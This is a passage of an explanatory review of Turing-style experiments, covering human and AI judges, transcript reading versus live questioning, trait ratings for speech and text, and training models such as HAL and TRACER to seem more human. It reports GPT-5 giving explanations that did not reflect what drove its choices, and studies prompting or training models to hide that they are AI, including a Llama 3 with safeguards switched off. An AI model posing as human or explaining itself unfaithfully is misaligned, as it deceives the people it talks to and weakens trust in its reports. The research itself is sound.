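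A German study found that people were better judges than chatbots, the opposite of the Hamburg result. According to *Chatbots mit Persönlichkeit?*, a November 2026 press release from Johannes Gutenberg-Universität Mainz, ten people and six chatbots judged whether a human or a language model had written each of 140 self-descriptions. Humans had written half of them and seven language models the other half. People were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, although the two best chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, matched the average person. The models that wrote the texts included old or small ones such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Phi-3. People said they had looked for length and for stilted, technical language, cues that probably still work on models like these. The Mainz result is therefore compatible with Hamburg's, but it rules out any general claim that AI judges are better than people.

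### Can judges say what guided them?

The San Diego and Finnish researchers learned how judges decide largely by asking them for their reasons. To check how far such reasons can be trusted, Zhao and colleagues added a third level, meta-readout, to encoding and readout. Meta-readout is the match between the features judges report and the features that predict their choices.

GPT-4o recorded which of the 12 features each explanation mentioned, and whether the judge treated more of that feature as a sign of a human or of an AI. To check this coding, two researchers coded a tenth of the explanations themselves and refined GPT-4o's instructions until its codes closely matched theirs. The team then averaged the codes within each group of judges and calculated their alignment with the readout weights.

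People who judged GPT-4's answers scored 0.64 when looking for the AI and 0.62 when looking for the human, so their explanations were a fair guide to their choices. GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.30 in both tasks, well below the people who judged the same answers. It named many of the features that predicted its choices but got the direction of some wrong. For instance, it described an analytical tone, high readability and plenty of detail as signs of an AI, but when choosing, it tended to treat all three as signs of a human.

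Zhao and colleagues link this to research in which language models gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. GPT-5 may have learned common descriptions of AI prose from its training data and repeated them without using them to reach its answers.

Part of the mismatch could come from the method, though. Each readout weight shows the effect of one feature with the other 11 held constant. Suppose analytical answers also tend to have dense punctuation. GPT-5 might find such answers machine-like overall and cite their analytical style as the reason, yet pick the more analytical answer as the human one when the punctuation is equal. The regression would then make an honest explanation look reversed.

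People's higher score compares the average explanation of a large group with the group's average behaviour. Each person gave only one verdict, so the score isn't evidence that any individual knew what had swayed them. It does give some support to asking a pool of human judges for their reasons and looking for patterns. An AI judge's explanations are less reliable, even when its verdicts are better.

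### From written answers to conversation

The Hamburg judges couldn't ask questions. In the imitation game, a judge who notices something odd can ask about it, but as Schnell points out, a finished text provides no new evidence. The right question might expose a difference that none of the Strange Stories answers contained, so a judge who overlooks punctuation might still identify the same model in conversation.

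Nobody told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to pose as a human, either. Typos and punctuation are among the easiest things to change with a prompt, and the San Diego persona prompt included an instruction to leave off full stops. If GPT-5 had been given a prompt like that, the regression might have misclassified its text, as the human judges did. The 92.5% applies to what the model writes without instructions to seem human.

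Hager and colleagues' benchmark fills much of this gap, because its transcripts come from conversations in which machines were trying to pass as human. Most judges did much worse when the machine had been given a persona prompt. GPT-5.5 identified the human in 93% of the pairs without a persona but only 58% of those with one, and the accuracy of the people who had judged the original games fell from 69% to 40%. But GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable a text's words are to a language model, did about as well with the persona as without it, and was right in 89% of all pairs.

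The persona had therefore changed the features that people and GPT-5.5 relied on, but left other traces in the text. In these games, at least, the persona models fooled people because of poor readout, meaning that people missed these traces. The differences were still encoded in the conversations, as they were in the written answers.

The remaining differences don't necessarily matter. When the machine was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 was right every time. GPTZero seems to detect statistical patterns typical of language models, and a program can lack those patterns and still be nothing like a person. The Hamburg regression has a similar limitation. It would rate a person who checks their spelling and uses a lot of commas as more like GPT-5, even though neither habit makes them less human.

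The differences may also depend on which people the model is compared with. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 12%. Schnell attributes this to the lack of a single source of "human writing" to compare a model with. A mathematician, a schoolchild and someone writing in a second language all write differently, and a model's style varies with its prompt. The distance measured between GPT-5 and one group of people on eight stories may therefore not hold for another group.

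A list of features can also miss something that readers notice. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, and about half of them had been warned that a detector would scan their work. Judges who didn't know that everyone had used AI compared the pieces in pairs and chose the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. The preference was small but statistically significant over 1,999 comparisons, yet the two groups of texts didn't differ on any feature that Tabach measured. With so few writers, two or three with a distinctive style could have produced the result. If the effect is real, a regression on chosen features gives only a lower limit on the information in a text.

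The Hamburg design removed a difference in accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a difference in punctuation. In the answers collected for the GPT-4 comparison, people earned full marks on 295 of 400 (74%), and GPT-4 on 119 of 120. Most people aren't right that often, but the researchers kept only the full-mark answers and showed each judge just one from each source. A judge who had read all eight answers from one person and all eight from GPT-4, including the mistakes, could often have told them apart by which got more stories right.

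## Reading transcripts or asking questions: how the judge's role changes the result

The Hamburg judges read finished answers, while the judges in San Diego, Canterbury and Finland questioned their witnesses. Turing thought the questions mattered, and compared the game to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". If he was right, people who can only read should be worse at spotting machines, and we can learn little from live games about how well people judge the finished text they come across every day.

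### New readers for old games

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave new judges transcripts of earlier live games and asked whether the witness was a human or a machine. They call this a displaced test when the new judge is a person and an inverted test when it is a language model. The live judges had been right 64.8% of the time. On the same games, people who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. The transcript judges also took the most successful GPT-4 witness for a human more often than they did the actual human witnesses.

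The two models could have scored that far below 50% by calling every witness human, rather than by getting humans and machines the wrong way round. A judge that does this gets all the humans right and all the machines wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of witnesses who are human. In the group's next experiment, that share was 36%.

The 16-point gap between live judges and readers is also hard to interpret, because the judges and readers came from different groups. In their 2025 replication, Rathi and colleagues drew both from the same population. In the live part, 111 undergraduates played 616 two-party games, 395 with a machine as the witness (mostly GPT-4o) and 221 with another student. Fifty people then read 50 transcripts each, and GPT-4o read them too.

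| Judge in the 2025 study | Right about humans | Right about machines | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| People reading transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 25% | 49% |

This time the readers were only 4 points behind the live judges, and the difference isn't statistically significant. With this many verdicts, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about 8 points, or somewhat more, since each transcript had several readers. Readers recognised humans as well as the live judges did, but they may have been somewhat worse at identifying machines.

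So most of the 2024 gap probably came from who the readers were, not from their inability to ask questions. The two studies used different models, so we can't subtract one gap from the other, but the agreement between judges fits this explanation. Readers from a different population reached the same verdict as the live judge in 55% of cases, and readers from the same population did so in 68%. This is a problem for anyone who wants the game to measure a property of the machine, because the live judge and the readers saw the same text.

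Asking questions helped so little partly because the readers still saw the answers to someone else's questions, including any good ones. There may also have been few good questions, since so much of the San Diego games consisted of small talk. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the judges didn't know which questions would expose a model, or that the models could cope with whatever people asked. An experiment with skilled interrogators could help show which explanation is right. If the problem was the questions, skilled interrogators should do clearly better than the original judges, and so should people who read the skilled interrogators' transcripts.

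The live judges could also see how long a witness took to reply, which the transcripts left out, but this timing doesn't seem to have helped them much either.

### GPT-4o called nearly everyone human

GPT-4o's 49% looks like guessing, but it wasn't. It called 81% of all witnesses human, and most of the witnesses were machines. Sensitivity (d′) corrects for such a habit. If a hit is calling a human "human" and a false alarm is calling a machine "human", GPT-4o's sensitivity is:

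z(92%) − z(75%) ≈ 1.41 − 0.67 ≈ 0.73

The same calculation gives about 0.69 for the people who read the transcripts and 0.81 for the live judges. These differences are well within the margin of error. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but their figures support the narrower claim that it was much too willing to say "human". If half the witnesses had been human, GPT-4o would have been right 58.5% of the time and the readers 63%. Newer models such as GPT-5 do better, at least when they compare two texts side by side.

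Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to find out whether a machine acting as the judge has a human-like sense of other minds. Under his proposal, the machine should make the same mistakes that people make, so accuracy isn't enough. GPT-4o did poorly by that standard too. Its agreement with the live judges was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between human readers and live judges. But the readers agreed with one another only moderately (0.54), so it is unclear whose mistakes a model should copy.

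Every kind of judge usually mistook GPT-4o for a human when it played the slangy character that had done best in earlier games. Live judges did so 77% of the time, transcript readers 84%, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, 95%. Readers identified actual humans as human only 73% of the time. They recognised ELIZA as a machine in 88% of cases, so they weren't simply credulous.

### Six tasks and 72,191 verdicts

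The judges in San Diego read interrogations, but in the largest study of this kind, people judged material that had not been produced to unmask a machine. The final version of that study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026, almost four years after the first preprint. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* is an earlier version.

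The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three tasks involved language: captioning a picture, giving the first word that a cue brings to mind, and chatting about a set topic such as films or sport. The other three were naming the main colour of a picture, naming three things in it, and looking at it while a device tracked eye movements (the AI systems predicted where a person would look). Then 1,916 people judged whether a person or a machine had produced the answers, mostly seeing one answer at a time. Half of the answers came from machines. In the conversation task, the judges read an exchange of up to 24 messages.

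The study's main score, imitation detectability, is the average of the percentage of human answers that judges call human and the percentage of machine answers that they call machine-made. Guessing gives 50%, and so does calling every answer human.

| Task | People right about human answers | People right about machine answers | People's average | Simple AI judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
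| Picture captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Higher than people's |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Lower than people's |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

People were barely better than chance at every task, but some of them may not have been trying. The researchers mixed in obvious fakes, such as a caption that repeated one word, and judges on average spotted these more than 75% of the time. By the reasoning applied earlier to ELIZA, up to half of the verdicts could have been guesses. Even if half were, the attentive judges would have averaged only about 64% on conversation, so carelessness can't fully explain the poor results.

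Neither feedback nor a statement that half the answers were human made a significant difference. The feedback result seems to conflict with the Prague experiment, where readers improved by about ten points, though the Prague readers compared two passages, one of which was always human. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers better than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones.

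Most of the systems were old, and some predated ChatGPT. When the researchers later had GPT-4o do all six tasks, judges scored between 44% and 56%.

### A simple program that outdid the readers

The "simple AI judges" in the table are support vector machines, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. A language model turns each caption or sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the support vector machine learns from labelled examples to separate human text from machine text. The caption judge was not given the pictures. The conversation judge was more accurate than people, even though it was given one sentence at a time and they read the whole exchange.

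Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Meta, was the hardest chatbot for people to recognise as a machine, but the easiest for the program to detect from its sentences. In conversations between two machines, people judged Blenderbot to be human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did the speakers in conversations between two humans (64%).

Much of the program's advantage came from its training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many labelled examples as people had received in the feedback experiment, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversation, while the program still did better on word association. The program also did slightly worse than people on conversation when judging a chatbot that was not in its training examples.

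The study also compared how well captioning systems fooled people with how they scored on BLEU and CIDEr, two standard measures of caption quality. Both measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. These scores were only weakly related to how well the systems fooled people. For example, GIT had better captioning scores than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how a mistake can be humanlike with a half-hidden dog that people and a machine both mistake for a wolf. GPT-4, by contrast, described one picture correctly but left out what people found striking about it.

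The researchers take this as a reason to test imitation separately, since ordinary benchmarks don't measure it. That seems right, but the result also counts against inferring specific human traits from a pass. Matching the wording of human captions is one measure of human-likeness, and it apparently had little to do with whether judges accepted a caption as human. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one task and nine systems.

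### The same study, with live questions

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that chatbots did so well with readers, so they also built a live three-party game for mobile phones. The judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and after 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges had to say which was which. Judges were right every time, even though ChatGPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators when people only read its conversations.

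The researchers offer several reasons for the contrast:

- The live judges were trying to unmask someone, while the speakers in the transcripts were just talking and nobody had asked them to work out who their partner was.
- Live judges chose the topic. They could ask about age or family, where the model struggled to express values and feelings even with an invented biography, or about technical chemistry, where it knew more than most people would.
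- The model sometimes gave itself away, for instance by refusing a question about politics or killing on the grounds that it was an AI program.
- The humans typed on phones, and the model's replies still differed from theirs in length and timing despite word limits and artificial delays.

Some of these have nothing to do with asking good questions. Judges were right even when they were allowed a single exchange, which leaves no chance to follow up a suspicious answer. They also had a human and a machine side by side, and the transcripts suggest that this helps on its own. Readers identified the machine 56% of the time when it was talking to a human, but only 43% of the time when both speakers were machines. (The paper states this comparison the wrong way round in one sentence, but its figures are clear.)

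In another version, the human witnesses tried to pass for machines, and judges still got every verdict right. Perhaps people are bad at imitating chatbots. The judges may also have relied on speed or typing style, which a person on a phone can't easily change.

To see how much the refusals mattered, the researchers ran 188 more trials with 28 judges and a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had its safeguards switched off. The judges were no longer perfect, though they did better in longer conversations of up to eight exchanges. Because the model also changed, we can't say that refusals explained the judges' earlier perfect score, but they probably contributed, and they are the factor a developer can most easily remove. GPT-3.5 had already fooled half of the live judges in San Diego's 2024 two-party games, where it had a persona prompt and the judges had no human to compare it with.

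The jump from 57% to 100% is therefore a poor estimate of how much asking questions helps a judge. The 2025 San Diego study gives a better estimate, about 4 points, because its live judges and readers gave verdicts on the same games. The phone game does show that a model can do well with readers of ordinary chat and still fail completely as soon as someone sets out to expose it.

### Moral arguments and the wish to agree

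Readers' opinion of a text can also affect their guess about who wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, had people read short justifications of choices in 60 scenarios. Some scenarios were trivial, and others were dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The justifications came from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source of each justification, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it.

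People were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, apparently because the newer model was more pedantic and kept repeating the wording of the question. They took long answers as a sign of a machine, and typos and the first person as signs of a human. These cues were reasonable, since the models wrote longer answers, rarely made mistakes and said "I" less often.

Garcia and colleagues then had a model rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and contain typos. Accuracy with 77 new participants fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Typos were now about equally common in human and machine answers, yet people still treated them as a sign of a human. Use of the first person still helped people tell the answers apart, because the rewriting wasn't meant to change it. This was a small-scale version of the persona prompt, and it made human and machine answers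 harder to tell apart for people who could only read the text.

Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. But in footbridge-type dilemmas, where the participant would have to harm someone in person, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. They seem to have liked the models' reasoning while thinking a person had written it.

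Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI and suggest that people favour their own group. The data also fit another explanation, that people first decide whether they agree with an answer and then assume that a sensible one must be human. The labels weren't assigned at random, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is even partly right, a verdict of "human" partly reflects the judge's agreement, which has little to do with how human-like the writing is.

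However, a machine can fail the test even when judges prefer its answers. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare moral explanations by people and by GPT-4. At first the participants assumed that people had written everything, and they rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. After learning that a computer had written some of the explanations, they could identify which ones at a rate better than chance. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 failed because its answers seemed too good.

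### Which test is closer to daily life

Rathi and colleagues argued in 2024 that people often meet AI by reading its exchanges with somebody else. Thousands of people may read a public forum post that only a handful reply to. Aharoni and colleagues defend their short, one-off readings as close to how people use a chatbot to look something up. Reading is the more realistic format for news, reviews and forum posts. A format that allows questions is more realistic for scams and dating apps, where the target can ask them. But the target usually talks to one stranger at a time, without a human alongside for comparison, so the two-party game is a better model than the three-party one.

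The displaced test is less realistic than it sounds, since few people read interrogations. The six-task study's chats about films and sport are closer to what appears online, and in those chats GPT-3.5 was hard to recognise, though it lost every live game on the phone app. So a model's failure in a strict three-party game is weak evidence that people will notice it elsewhere. Success in that game is better evidence that a model will go unnoticed elsewhere, at least for a model with a good persona, since the slangy GPT-4o fooled both live judges and readers.

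In all of these experiments, judges learn at some point that some of the text comes from a machine. People scrolling through a forum get no such warning, and most of the friends in the Illinois study never suspected that one of the players was an AI. The first half of Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, before anyone had mentioned a computer, is the closest to ordinary reading. But it can't provide a detection rate, because asking people whether a machine wrote something warns them that one might have.

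## Eighteen traits in speech and thirty-two in text: what a pass or fail leaves out

Every game ends with the judge choosing "human" or "machine", whether the judge asked the questions or only read the answers. The judge may have noticed a forgotten detail, a forced joke and an oddly formal phrase, but only the choice counts toward the score. Two systems with different faults can therefore get the same score, as ELIZA and GPT-4o did in San Diego, and a developer can't tell from the score alone what to fix.

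In this invented example, raters score two systems on four traits, from 1 (like a machine) to 5 (like a human), and judges then play against both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers what the other person said | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Doesn't contradict itself | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Sounds spontaneous | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Disagrees when a person would | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Win rate | 40% | 40% |

System A needs a more relaxed manner, while System B needs a better memory. A developer who saw only the bottom row might spend months improving System A's memory. Running more games would make the 40% more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two systems. If a system either has or lacks each of 18 traits, it can have any of 2¹⁸ = 262,144 profiles, and a single number can't show which one it has.

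A developer can learn something from verdicts, for example by changing a single feature and playing again, as Jones and Bergen did with spelling errors in 2023. But detecting a ten-point change reliably takes nearly 400 games per version, so trying 18 traits one at a time would take more than 7,000 games. The developer would also have to guess which traits to try. Having someone rate the traits directly is quicker, and researchers have done this for both speech and text.

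### Nine voice systems and 397 listeners

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. Three came from American companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and six from Chinese ones, including Qwen3, Kimi-K1.5 and Doubao-Pro 1.5.

Volunteers chatted with the systems in a recording studio, in Chinese or English, about everyday subjects, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. In trial runs the systems often said they were AI assistants, so the researchers usually gave them a role. In one prompt, they cast the system as the speaker's mother, about to hear about a poor maths result, and told it not to mention its identity. In other prompts, they also asked for more human-like expression. They discarded recordings in which a system still revealed that it was an AI.

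For comparison, the researchers used conversations between two people and "pseudo-human" conversations, in which text-to-speech programs read scripts aloud. Some scripts were lightly edited real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They also evened out pauses and volume so that listeners couldn't base their judgments on a slow connection or a bad microphone.

The judges were 397 people who played an online game with points and a public leaderboard. They listened to recordings and gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Like the transcript readers in San Diego, they couldn't ask questions.

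No system passed. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% of the time (Qwen3 in English) and 31% (Kimi-K1.5 in English). They recognised actual humans as human 70% of the time in Chinese and 87% in English. The English figures probably rest on very few verdicts, because the rate for human speakers across both languages was also 70%, the same as for Chinese alone. Kimi's lead in English may therefore be due to chance, especially as its rate in Chinese was only 11%.

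Overall, the listeners were right 73% of the time. Always answering "machine" would have scored about 67%, because about two-thirds of the recordings contained a machine. But the listeners did distinguish between the two, calling 70% of the humans human and only 16% of the speech-to-speech systems, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and those least familiar 64%, which adds to the mixed evidence on whether experience helps.

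These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The San Francisco company Tavus tested its own Griffin-Lite, a model for live video calls, on 54 people. After one minute, 26 of them (48%) took it for a human, compared with 2.4% for Tavus's previous system, according to an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people would have taken a human caller for human. It also doesn't show how Griffin-Lite still differs from a person. A benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia is more useful for that because it scores separate parts of a video conversation. Griffin-Lite came close to the human reference on that benchmark, and its main remaining fault was responding more slowly than people do.

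### Good memory, flat voice

To find out why the nine systems failed, Li and colleagues asked raters to score the recordings on 18 traits. Five speech experts had drawn up the list by asking GPT-4o what distinguishes human from machine speech and refining its answers using published research.

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, vagueness, fillers such as "um", metaphor and implied meaning |
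| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress on the right words, non-verbal sounds that express emotion |
| Sounds of the body | Breath and saliva noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | Excessive agreement and apology, language that sounds written |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice |

The raters were 36 graduate students in AI who didn't know whether the speaker was human. They scored each trait from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like), giving a 3 if it pointed neither way or didn't come up.

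The systems scored close to humans on memory and logic and pronounced words well, but their delivery was poor. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or "probably" or took an audible breath. The emotion in their words scored lower than people's, and the emotion in their voices scored lower still. Their persona was too agreeable and too formal. A system might respond to someone's plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

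The trait ratings can help a developer decide what to improve. With only the failing scores, a developer could easily have made the wrong change, such as building a model that reasons better. The text-to-speech recordings suggest that a better voice wouldn't be enough either. In Chinese, listeners took one of the text-to-speech programs for human 37% of the time, more often than any of the nine systems, although its voice was also synthetic. Its scripts followed or imitated real conversations, so their content probably helped as well as the voice.

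The good scores for memory and logic come from conversations of under a minute, in which a system has little to forget and few chances to contradict itself. The list of 18 traits also omits interruption, a clear difference between these systems and people. The researchers discarded many of the human conversations because the speakers kept interrupting each other, which many of the systems couldn't do.

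A more serious weakness is that three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, by about two points on average. Some changes surely corrected careless ratings. But an expert who knows that a voice is synthetic may well hear flatter intonation in it, so the final ratings may exaggerate the gaps an uninformed listener would hear between humans and machines. The direction of the findings is easier to trust than their size, since judges in other experiments also complained of formality and politeness.

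### An AI judge that shows its scores

Rating 18 traits by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues tried to automate the work. They first tested how well nine existing AI models that accept audio could detect whether the second speaker was a machine. On average, the models were right 45% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, below the 67% that anyone would get by always answering "machine".

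Most of the models were biased toward answering "human". GPT-4o's audio version called 96% of the humans human, but also 73% of the speech-to-speech systems and 99% of the text-to-speech recordings. Although its accuracy was only 41%, its sensitivity to the difference between humans and speech-to-speech systems was about 1.2, better than Gemini's 0.8. Like a pass or fail, accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-4o detected a good deal of this difference but set its threshold for "human" too low.

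The researchers then built their own judge from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that processes sound. It converts a recording into a hidden score, *z*, for each of the 18 traits. Four cut-points divide the scale for *z* into the five possible ratings, and the chance that a recording deserves a rating of *i* or lower is:

P(rating ≤ *i*) = σ(*Cᵢ* − *z*)

Here *Cᵢ* is a cut-point and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a speaker's intonation has a *z* of 1. The chance of a rating of 3 or lower is σ(0.5 − 1) ≈ 38%, which leaves 62% for a rating of 4 or 5. Treating the ratings as ordered, rather than as five unrelated labels, lets the model learn that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

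Finally, the judge multiplies each trait's score by a learned weight and adds up the results to decide between human and machine. Anyone can look up how much each trait contributed. For one machine recording, accurate pronunciation counted towards "human", but excessive agreement and unnaturally clear speech outweighed it.

This judge was right 96% of the time. It recognised 93% of the text-to-speech recordings, although its training had included none, and scored 97% on samples from three other collections of speech. When the researchers instead trained the same Qwen model directly on the labels "human" and "machine", it was right only 57% of the time and recognised 10% of the text-to-speech recordings. This suggests that a model learns more from ratings of many traits than from a single label, though the two training methods differed in other ways.

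With the ratings from before the experts' review, the judge scored 88%. The 96% is still a fair measure of how well it detects machines, because the researchers tested it on recordings whose source they knew. But the judge's explanations are less reliable. If experts lowered some intonation ratings because they knew the speaker was a machine, then a low intonation score from the judge partly indicates that the speaker is a machine and only partly that the voice is flat.

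Other automatic measures of speech also need to be checked against listeners' judgments. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial text-to-speech systems, each with eight voices. For two of the three automatic naturalness scores, a higher score predicted that listeners would find the voice less human. Listeners chose synthetic voices over human actors in 19% of the trials about human-likeness, but in 36% of the trials about whom they would rather talk to. A company that chooses a voice for its human-likeness could therefore miss the one its callers would rather talk to.

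### From 557 games to 32 statements

The list of traits for text comes from *HAL*, by Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) at the University of Rochester. They drew it from the game transcripts that Jones and Bergen (2025) released with *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their three-party study. *HAL* excluded every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 of 1,116. The human judges had been right in 55% of those games.

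The judges' written reasons were too inconsistent and too often wrong to use, so the researchers had AI judges read each pair of conversations, pick the human and give three to five reasons. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 65%, and the researchers kept its 2,735 reasons. A program grouped similar reasons into 53 clusters, and a language model condensed these into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style" or "Uses casual, playful humor".

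Next, GPT-5 rated each conversation separately, scoring from 1 to 5 how well each statement described the witness. A logistic regression, the kind of statistical model used in Hamburg, then learned a weight for each statement. On conversations it hadn't learned from, it correctly classified witnesses as human or machine 77% of the time. GPT-5's own verdicts had been right only 65% of the time, even though it could compare the human and the machine side by side. GPT-5 was evidently better at detecting traits than at judging whether they indicated a human or a machine.

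The 16 statements with the largest weights did almost as well as all 32, so the researchers used those for the final score:

score = −2.66 + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*a*₁₆

Each *a* is a rating and each *w* is the weight of that statement. These are some of the weights:

| The witness … | Weight |
|---|---|
| keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| makes small typos and punctuates unevenly | 0.71 |
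| types in lowercase | 0.47 |
| gives simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| uses slang and abbreviations naturally | −0.22 |
| asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Brevity matters most by far. If a witness's brevity rating rises from 2 to 5 and nothing else changes, the score rises by 3 × 1.37 ≈ 4.1, which multiplies the odds that the witness is human by about 60. The same rise in the typo rating multiplies the odds by about eight.

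The negative weights are odder, because GPT-5 had named all 16 traits as signs of a human, yet nine of them counted towards a machine. This may partly be a side effect of the regression, as it may have been in Hamburg. But negative weights make sense for models whose prompt told them to use slang and show an interest in internet culture. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they took colloquial language for a sign of a human.

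To see whether the score works elsewhere, Hasan and colleagues applied it to 146 conversations from a study of how doctors talk to cancer patients. Half of the patients were human actors and half were GPT-3.5. If we pick one conversation of each kind at random, the human one has the higher score 91% of the time. That is a good result in a very different setting, though GPT-3.5 is an old model and wrote longer replies than the actors.

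### Training a model on the score

Hasan and colleagues wanted a score they could use to train models as well as describe them. They had several language models write seven conversations for each of 1,800 invented patients, and scored them all. Whenever two conversations for the same patient had clearly different scores, they marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used these 7,175 pairs to fine-tune seven open models with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one. Scores rose for models of every size, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

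To find out whether people noticed, the researchers asked 69 participants to play a doctor, chat side by side with two chatbots playing patients, and say which seemed more human. A confident choice counted as a full win and a hesitant one as three-quarters of a win.

| Model | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% |

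The training probably helped, but the evidence is limited. The totals imply that only 108 of the 326 comparisons were directly between the two versions of Qwen, and their Elo ratings predict that the trained version would win about 55% of those. The 62% shows that people found the model more human-like than two other models. No human took part as a patient, so it isn't a win rate against humans, as it would be in the imitation game.

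Of the 55 participants who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned short replies, 18 mentioned signs of AI such as long dashes, and 17 mentioned excessive politeness. Short replies were also the trait that training rewarded most and that changed most in the model. So HAL may have succeeded by training Qwen to write the short replies that both GPT-5 and the participants associated with humans.

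Because the score has separate parts, Hasan and colleagues could check for side effects, which a win rate wouldn't have allowed. They found that the trained model varied less from one conversation to the next on several traits, including brevity and follow-up questions. This may make it less human-like, since people differ in how much they write, and a model that is always brief doesn't reproduce that variety.

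### Customers without typos

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tallies the traits that make a speaker seem non-human in another kind of conversation. Its model, also called TRACER, plays the customer in chats with a company's AI assistant, so that the company can test the assistant without real customers. Trained annotators compared 500 real chats with simulated ones based on the same customer profile. They said which was real and chose reasons for finding a customer non-human from a fixed list.

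| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fine-tuned model | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks human imperfection | 97% | 12% | 3% |
| Gives too much information at once | 87% | 3% | 1% |
| Is too cooperative | 81% | 30% | 27% |
| Has an overly neat structure | 43% | 30% | 17% |
| Doesn't fit the customer profile | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Annotators right about which chat was real | Over 98% | 62% | 49.5% |

The customers Gemini simulated wrote without typos, fillers or unfinished sentences, explained their whole problem at once and did whatever the assistant asked. The fine-tuned model had learned from real chats, and TRACER went through a further stage of training. At 49.5%, TRACER passes the test by most definitions, but annotators found more than a quarter of its customers too cooperative, a fault that a pass-or-fail result would not show.

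The annotators' instructions named typos and fillers as signs of a human, and the list of reasons they chose from included "lack of human imperfection". The 97% partly shows how often they applied a cue they had been given. But the instructions were the same for every model, so the fall from 97% to 3% does reflect a change in the text.

Adding random mistakes might not work. The instructions also warned that a good AI might plant typos, and *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model would have to learn the mistakes average people normally make.

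A model can write much like a customer and still make different decisions, as the fine-tuned model did. Annotators rarely found its customers too perfect, and they identified the real chat only 62% of the time. But just 12% of its customers left their contact details with the company, compared with 51% of real customers. Nobody could have noticed this gap from a single pair of chats, because some real customers leave their details and some don't. It became clear only across thousands of chats. TRACER's extra training rewarded the model for following the way real customers' interest rose and fell, and for ending the chat at the same level of interest. After that, 50% of its customers left their details.

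### Whose idea of a human?

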